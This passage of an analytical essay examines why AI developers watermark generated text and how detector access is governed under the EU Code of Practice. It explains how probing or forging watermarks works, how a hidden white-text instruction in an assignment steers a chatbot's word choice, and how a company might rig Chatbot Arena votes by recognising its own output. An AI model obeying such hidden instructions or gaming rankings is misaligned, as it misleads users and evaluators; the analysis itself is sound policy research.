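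Less is known about other developers. Meta signed the Code, and its researchers had developed the TextSeal watermark, but InfoQ (2026) mentions Meta's marking only in connection with images, audio and video. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance were not on the Commission's list in November. A developer can mark its text without signing, so their absence is only weak evidence that they don't. Hamamoto found no documentation of a text watermark in xAI's Grok chatbot. DeepSeek has written about filtering its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, but there is no public sign that it watermarks its own text for the same purpose.

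### How much the history proves

A company's stated reasons are weak evidence of its motives. A company announcing a change that customers may dislike will naturally cite the law, whatever else it hopes to gain. Its choices about when and where to mark text are more informative, but these also have several possible explanations.

Let B be what a company gains from cleaner training data, K the cost of building the watermark and its detector, and L the loss from customers who prefer unmarked text. Without a law, the company has a reason to mark only if

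B > K + L

A legal duty adds the risk of a fine to the left side. It also lowers L, because rivals in the same market must mark their text too. The ChatGPT users who said they would use it less were asked about a case in which a rival did not add watermarks. The 2026 launches are therefore compatible with developers having a moderate interest in clean data that was too small to outweigh their fear of losing customers while rivals' text stayed unmarked.

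L can include more than lost subscriptions. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* argues that AI providers have little motivation to produce evidence that their own tools were misused. A private detector doesn't entirely avoid this problem, since a court might order the company to run it.

B has probably grown since 2023, when the web contained far less generated text. A company that saw no need for a watermark then might want one now. But text marked in 2023 would be recognisable in a crawl from 2026, so a company that foresaw the problem had good reason to start marking text before it became serious.

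OpenAI's decision in October 2026 to leave its text watermark off for most users is much harder to explain if the company had a strong interest in clean data. It had already built the watermark and was about to use it in the EU. Anthropic was marking text worldwide and Google was marking most of its own, so customers who disliked watermarks had fewer alternatives than in 2023. About a quarter of crawlable web pages contained AI text. OpenAI may turn the watermark on for the remaining users later, and its concern about false accusations may be sincere, but a company that expected much from cleaner data would surely have moved faster.

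Marks on images had come much earlier, and OpenAI added SynthID watermarks to audio at the end of July, just before Article 50 applied. OpenAI had said in 2024 that it was giving priority to images and audio because people widely considered them riskier, which is enough to explain why they were marked before text. Clean data could also have been part of the reason for marking images early, since image developers try hard to keep generated pictures out of their training data.

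No one can rule out secret marking, as in the private scheme that Liu and colleagues propose, but the secret may not last. Hamamoto cites research in which outsiders approximated a secret watermarking rule through a public API for less than $50. In OpenAI's case, the insiders who spoke to The Wall Street Journal described a tool that could be switched on but had not been. If OpenAI were now secretly marking text worldwide, its statement that it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch" would be misleading, and the company would have to answer for that to customers and regulators.

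The law explains what Anthropic and OpenAI did much better than clean data does, but either could explain Google's earlier start. Liu and colleagues argued in October 2025 that regulation alone would not bring watermarks into wide use, yet within a year two leading companies had introduced them because of it. They also warned that a law applies only within its jurisdiction, and OpenAI's default marking applies only in the EU.

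### If the law weakened

If the EU repealed the marking duty or stopped enforcing it, companies would already have paid to build their watermarks. They would keep marking if the gain from cleaner data exceeded the running costs and the loss of customers. The running costs are small, and Anthropic says a watermarked model costs the same to serve. OpenAI plans to open-source textGrain, which would also make it cheaper for other developers to start. A modest interest in clean data was never enough to make companies introduce watermarks, but it might then be enough for them to keep using them.

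Companies would again worry more about losing customers. As soon as one major company dropped its watermark, the others would face a rival without one, as in OpenAI's survey question. Some people already want unmarked text. According to CREATe, a developer named Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says removes Claude's watermark, and he denied that it was meant to enable fraud.

OpenAI doesn't watermark text by default where the law doesn't require it, and it would probably switch off the European default if the law were repealed. Google is the most likely to continue, since it started without being legally required to. Anthropic is harder to predict. It would have to turn off something that works, and it has another use for a mark it can detect, since it accuses rivals of copying Claude on a large scale. But it has never presented worldwide marking as a goal in itself, and OpenAI's launch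 suggests that limiting watermarks to one region is feasible.

Lawmakers gave existing systems four extra months to comply, which offered a small indication of how developers act before a requirement takes effect. OpenAI announced its plans after two months. Anthropic used part of the time to add watermarks to older models, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one by early November, some weeks before the deadline. However, both companies knew they would have to act by then.

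A weaker law might also change who can detect the watermarks. The Code requires companies to let certain outsiders check text for a watermark, which doesn't help a company clean its own training data. Without this requirement, a company could keep watermarking its text and close the detector to everyone else, while still using it to filter its training data.

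## Would marks made for data cleaning serve rivals and the public?

A company that marks text only to clean its own training data does not need to let anyone else detect the mark. A journalist would want the detector to give a reliable answer about one suspicious document, while a rival developer would want quick, rough answers about a billion web pages.

### What cleaning needs and what the public needs

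| | Developer cleaning its own data | Member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Who can detect the mark | The developer alone | Anyone, or an expert they can ask |
| Robustness | Survives copying and light edits | Survives deliberate attempts to remove it |
| False positives | Cost a little human text | Can lead to a false accusation |
| Misses | Leave some generated text in the data | Can make a fake look genuine |
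| Short texts | Can leave them to other filters | Often what people want to check, such as posts and reviews |
| Other developers' content | Useful but not essential | Essential, since a reader rarely knows which system to suspect |

A detector finds far fewer marked texts when its user can tolerate only a few false positives. The simplified watermark described earlier raises the share of favoured words from 50% to 55%. A developer that accepts a 5% false positive rate, close to Open Pangram's, would find 94% of marked texts of 1,000 words and 41% of those of 200 words. A university that checks 100,000 honest essays a year and will tolerate about ten false accusations needs a rate of 0.01%. It would find only 29% of the longer texts and 1% of the shorter ones.

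Missed detections also matter more to a reader than to a developer. OpenAI tested textGrain in the EU's 24 official languages at a 1% false positive rate. Recall ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish, before the company strengthened the mark in the weaker languages. A developer that removes 42% of its own Romanian text from a crawl has made useful progress. But if a Romanian reader thinks there is a 50% chance that ChatGPT wrote a passage, a negative result would lower that chance only to 37%, even if ChatGPT marked everything it wrote.

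Editing widens the gap further. Rijo reports that the detector's recall drops to 17% once someone has changed a quarter of the words. This matters little for cleaning, but it gives a student who wants to hide chatbot use a rough idea of how much to rewrite.

### The argument for a private detector

Liu and colleagues identify four obstacles to watermarking text. Customers may move to a rival, someone has to decide who can use the detector, people can remove the mark, and a detected mark doesn't show how much of the work a person did. They argue that a developer that only wants to filter out its own text can avoid all four by using a weak mark that customers are unlikely to notice and keeping the detector private.

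The argument works for the developer, but most of the features that make marking easy to justify privately also make the mark useless to everyone else. Readers can't learn anything from a mark that customers never hear about. A closed detector spares the company disputes over access, but journalists and teachers can't use it. A weak mark fails against the people the public most wants to catch, because they have a reason to remove it.

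A company could even use a private detector to mislead the public. Liu and colleagues give the example of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from different models and vote for the better one. A company could recognise its own answers by their watermark, vote for them, and move up the rankings. The benefits they describe for developers therefore depend on them acting honestly.

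To detect misuse, they prefer a mark that a trusted outsider adds. For example, a teacher hides an instruction in an assignment, perhaps in white text on a white page, telling any chatbot to favour words that begin with certain letters. A student who pastes the whole assignment into a chatbot gets an essay with too many of these words. Suppose half of all words normally begin with the chosen letters and the instruction raises the share to 65%. A 300-word essay would then have about 150 such words if a person wrote it and 195 if the chatbot did. A person would use 195 or more by chance in about one in ten million essays.

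The teacher doesn't need the AI company's key or permission, so this is a clever way around the incentive problem. But it works only where someone controls the text that goes into the chatbot, which rules out most of what people read online. It also doesn't help developers clean text crawled from the web.

### Marking and opening the detector are separate decisions

A company that gains from marking its output must still decide whether to let others use the detector. If it is guided by its own interest, it will do so only if it gains from that too.

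Suppose cleaner data is worth 5 to a company, the watermark costs 1 to build and run, and a mark that only the company can detect drives away customers worth another 1. The company gains 3 by marking. If it opens the detector to teachers and employers, more customers leave and that loss rises from 1 to 6, so marking leaves the company 2 worse off than not marking. It will therefore mark its text and keep the detector closed. If a law required open detectors only from companies that chose to mark, this company would stop marking. The EU avoids that problem by making marking compulsory as well.

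#### A game between two developers

Two rival developers might not trade access to their detectors, even though each has something to offer the other. A simple game with invented numbers illustrates why. Each developer loses 2 by opening its detector, which accounts for the expense of running the service, the risk that outsiders learn to remove the mark, and the disadvantage of helping a competitor. Access to the other's detector is worth 3.

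| | B opens | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A opens | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 2, B gains 3 |
| A withholds | A gains 3, B loses 2 | Neither gains or loses |

If developers A and B both open access to their marks, each gains 1. But A does better by withholding access whatever B does, because it gains 3 instead of 1 if B opens and gains nothing instead of losing 2 if B withholds. The same is true for B, so both withhold and neither gains anything. Making access easier to provide doesn't solve this by itself. Even if opening access reduced a developer's payoff by only 0.1, the developer would still do 0.1 better by withholding.

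Developers crawl the web repeatedly, however, and this can change the outcome. Suppose each opens its detector for every new crawl as long as the other does, and closes it for good after being cheated. A developer then gains 1 per crawl by cooperating, or 3 once and nothing afterwards by cheating. Cheating therefore brings no advantage if each developer values the next crawl at least two thirds as much as the present one. It would also be fairly easy to detect, since B can generate text with A's public chatbot and check whether A's detector recognises it.

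A contract would work even without this patience. If A loses access whenever it closes its own detector, it can no longer take 3 and give nothing, so it must choose between gaining 1 and gaining nothing. The two would be wise to exchange access to a detection service rather than the keys themselves, because a key can't be taken back, and after a dispute the other side could still detect everything marked with it.

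A bargain is harder to reach when developers differ in size. Suppose A produces far more of the web's generated text than B, so that access to B's detector is worth only 1.5 to A. Exchanging access without payment would then leave A 0.5 worse off, while B would still gain 1. B could make the exchange worthwhile for A by paying it 0.75, leaving both 0.25 better off. A small developer that trains on the web but has few users may therefore have to buy access.

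The law could also change the result directly. A penalty of more than 2 for withholding would make opening the better choice whatever the other developer did. Liu and colleagues report that supporters of mandates compare watermarks to seat belts and food allergy labels. They argue that the harm from misuse falls on so many people that no single company has a strong financial reason to act. The same reasoning applies to shared detection, because most of the benefit goes to people other than the company paying for it.

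### Who can use the detectors now?

Google offers the widest public access to mark detection, though not for text. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google opened the detector to everyone on 6 October 2026. From 2025 until then, only selected testers, such as journalists and researchers, could use it. The website checks images, video and audio for marks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Kakao. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* adds that marks from Apple will follow soon.

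Using the site requires a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, which Google confirmed to Simons (2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Google also sets daily limits and forbids using software to check files in bulk.

OpenAI has a free web page that checks one image, audio file or PDF at a time, and detects only OpenAI's own marks. It also offers a verification API that other companies can build into their software. The API accepts one file per request and has strict rate limits, according to its programmers' guide, *Content provenance*. Organisations can apply for higher limits, but OpenAI reserves these mainly for public-interest work such as fact-checking, research and regulatory oversight, and excludes general business uses.

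Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies whose text watermarks came into use in 2026, require people to apply for access to their detectors. Anthropic accepts regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups. It also accepts some business customers that need to check their own Claude output for legal reasons. OpenAI considers research, academic and similar institutions that study text watermarks or how people understand them. Switching on the watermark does not entitle an API customer to use the detector.

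| Detector | What it recognises | Who can use it | Could a rival clean a large dataset with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Images, video and audio from four companies | Anyone with a suitable account | No, because of daily limits and the ban on bulk checks |
| OpenAI's verification API | OpenAI's images, audio and PDFs | API customers | No, but it could check samples |
| OpenAI's text detector | Text marked with textGrain | Approved research and similar institutions | No |
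| Anthropic's text detector | Text from supported Claude models | Approved organisations and some business customers | No |

The number of files alone would overwhelm these services. People make about a million SynthID checks a day, according to Rijo. At that rate, checking an image collection as large as Meituan's, which has 1.2 billion images, would take more than three years. For now, rivals can read only C2PA records in bulk, and those are often gone by the time a crawler finds the file.

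A rival could still learn from samples. OpenAI allows smaller evaluations through its API, within the default limits. Suppose a developer checks 100 randomly chosen images from a web site and finds OpenAI's mark in 20. The share of marked images on the whole site is probably between 12% and 28%, and the developer could decide to drop the site, as Tencent does with sources that contain many generated images. This would work for large sites, but not for the millions of small ones with only a few pictures each.

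Google may be better placed than its rivals to find generated images in the data it crawls. Four companies use versions of its image watermark, SynthID. Google's portal recognises all four companies' marks, while OpenAI's checker recognises only OpenAI's. Google therefore appears able to look for its partners' marks in its own crawls, unless its agreements with them forbid it. This could be an important advantage, since more than 100 billion images and videos carried SynthID marks by May 2026.

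### Why companies restrict their detectors

The clearest technical reason is probing, in which someone with unlimited use of a detector changes a text a little, checks it again, and repeats until the mark is gone. A 1,000-word text with the simplified watermark contains about 550 favoured words, and it has to lose 14 of them to pass as unmarked at a 1% false positive rate. A person who replaced words blindly would have to change more than 250, because a random replacement is nearly as likely to be a favoured word as the original was. If the detector reported an exact score, that person could keep only the replacements that lowered the score and finish after about 50 checks.

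A forger could also reverse the method, keeping the changes that raise the score, and make a typical human text of that length look marked after 37 successful replacements. This could make an honest student's essay look machine-written, or make a libellous article look like the output of a company's chatbot. False marks would harm data cleaners less, though a publisher that objected to AI training could add them to its own articles so that developers discarded them.

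Ordinary text watermarks use the same key to place and detect the mark, so publishing the key would make the mark even easier to remove or forge. OpenAI plans to open-source textGrain, which would let other companies mark text with their own keys but would not reveal OpenAI's. Researchers have also proposed watermarks that anyone can check but only the key's owner can place. These would prevent forgery, but a public detector would still help people remove the mark.

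Limiting the number of checks and giving only a yes or no answer slows probing, which is a good reason for the rules at Google and OpenAI, but it doesn't justify refusing all bulk access. A dataset builder submits millions of different documents once each, while someone probing submits many versions of the same document, and a detection service could tell these patterns apart. Liu and colleagues also warn that restricted access requires costly central infrastructure and raises questions of fairness, transparency and competition law.

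Privacy is another concern, because most detectors run on the company's computers and people have to upload what they want checked. A newspaper might not want to send a leaked document to Google or OpenAI. Rijo reports that Google deletes the file after returning a result but keeps a kind of fingerprint of it for 24 hours. OpenAI promises not to train on uploaded files, or to store them unless the law requires it. A rival developer would have a similar worry, since uploading its dataset would show a competitor what it planned to train on.

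Companies also doubt that the public would interpret text detection results correctly. OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations", a fair description given the recall figures above. This concern, like OpenAI's earlier worry about false accusations, matters much less for filtering a crawl.

### What the Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code goes some way towards opening detectors, though Bontcheva and colleagues wrote it with the public in mind, not rival developers. Companies that sign must provide a free way to detect each kind of mark they use, by publishing a specification, supplying software or running an online service. The general public must normally be able to check any content it may see.

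Text is the main exception because its watermarks are less reliable. Until better methods become standard, companies may limit the text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational bodies and civil society organisations. OpenAI's published criteria for its text detector look narrower, since they mention research, academic and similar institutions but not newsrooms or fact-checkers.

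The same kinds of organisation must get free access to detection with no limit on the number of requests. Google's public portal has daily limits, so the company has to offer these organisations another route. Rival developers are not on the list, so they can use a public image detector like anyone else but have no right to use one in bulk. The Code also encourages companies to apply rate limits as a defence against attacks.

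The free-access rule may discourage companies from serving rivals. Only providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use, and only if their detection service is expensive to run (an exception Freshfields describes as new in the final version). A large company that let rivals check billions of pages through its normal service would therefore bear the whole cost. It might be able to sell bulk access under a separate contract, but the Code does not address this.

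Other provisions would suit data cleaners. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise older marks, so text marked in 2026 should remain detectable in a crawl from 2030. A company may use uploaded content only to look for marks, with narrow exceptions such as preventing abuse, and must delete it immediately afterwards. If a company closes, however, it is required to give its detector only to the authorities, so data cleaners could not recognise the marked text it leaves on the web.

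#### Making detectors work together

Someone who doesn't know which system made a picture now has to try several detectors. IPTC points out that fact-checkers must upload each image to every provider's system by hand. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, publishes a guide for journalists that covers separate tools from several companies.

The Code requires signatories to deal with this by 2 February 2027. They can choose one or more of these solutions:

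- a standard connection that sends each query to the right detectors and returns results any checking program can interpret;
- a publicly readable sign in the content that shows which detector to use;
- a joint detector that a group of signatories runs and any other signatory can join;
- another solution that works about as well.

A standard connection to companies' detectors, a joint detector and a public sign would all help a fact-checker with one picture, but they would not all help a rival that has a billion to check. The standard connection saves the user from guessing which detector to try, but each company can still limit the number of queries, and a joint detector could have the same limits. A developer could read the public sign on its own computers without asking anyone.

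### Arrangements that could serve both

#### A public sign

A sign directing people to Google's detector also shows that the content probably came from an AI system the detector covers. That may be enough for a developer cleaning data. If the developer wants confirmation, it can query one detector instead of twenty, which avoids most of the false positives that come from checking many keys.

Anyone who can read the sign can also remove it or copy it onto a human photograph. Data cleaners can tolerate some removal and forgery, but the public is better protected if the company also embeds a secret watermark, as the Code already requires for images. The watermark would remain if someone removed the sign, and a detector could identify a false sign because the photograph would lack the watermark.

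A publicly readable watermark looks like the best way to serve both interests for images, audio and video. An earlier draft of the Code required one for all three, according to Freshfields, but the final version made it one option among several. Text is harder to mark this way, because if everyone can read a pattern of word choices, simple software can rewrite it. Hidden characters would be easier to read but also easier to delete.

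#### Bulk access for dataset builders

A company could accept large collections from approved dataset builders, reject any that contain many versions of the same document, and return the results a few days later. This would make probing slow and easy to notice. Universities that build open training collections already have a good claim to this access, since the Code lists educational and research institutions among those entitled to unlimited checks. If the universities published the cleaned data, rival developers could use it too.

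But in practice the companies decide who qualifies. A university that cleaned data for a commercial developer might look like a rival's agent, and OpenAI doesn't give its higher limits to services that resell its checks as part of data analysis. The public would benefit only indirectly, through better open models and better research on how much of the web is AI-generated.

#### Labels in web-crawl archives

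Many developers start from the same Common Crawl snapshots, so it is wasteful for each to check every page. Common Crawl could publish a list of the pages on which detectors had found marks. A developer that cleans its own copy of a snapshot already knows which pages carry its mark, so it could send Common Crawl the addresses of those pages without handing over its keys or uploading a private dataset to a competitor.

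Such a list would be less useful to an attacker than a live detector would, because someone testing changes to a text would have to publish each version, wait for the next crawl, and hope the crawler visited the page.

The greater difficulty is that a public list would label some human-written pages as machine-written. With a 1% false positive rate, it would wrongly include about 9.6 million of the 960 million human-written pages in the earlier example. A developer can do without those pages, but a small business may object to having its web site publicly listed as machine-written, especially if search engines use the list. A rate of 0.01% would reduce the errors to about 96,000 pages, but the detector would then miss most marked pages of 1,000 words. The archive could instead publish only the share of marked pages on each large site, or give the full list to dataset builders who agree not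 to publish it, though either choice would help developers more than readers.

#### Reciprocal access

Developers could also agree to run each other's detectors on their crawls and to end access for any developer that stopped contributing. This would remove the temptation to use others' detectors without contributing, and it would bring coverage much closer to the level at which marks clearly help with cleaning. The joint detector in the Code would be a natural place to start, because its members will already have agreed on technical standards and how to protect confidential information.

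The agreement would need fair terms for small developers. If a few leading companies shared clean data only among themselves, competition authorities might well scrutinize the arrangement. The Code requires a joint detector to be open to any signatory, but it doesn't require the members to offer bulk checks.

Even an agreement among all signatories would leave gaps. xAI and the image company Midjourney are missing from the European Commission's list, and no agreement can reveal marks in output that an open model never marked. Reciprocal access would also do nothing for the public unless the members let outsiders check individual items. They would have little commercial reason to do so, since outsiders have no detector to offer in exchange.
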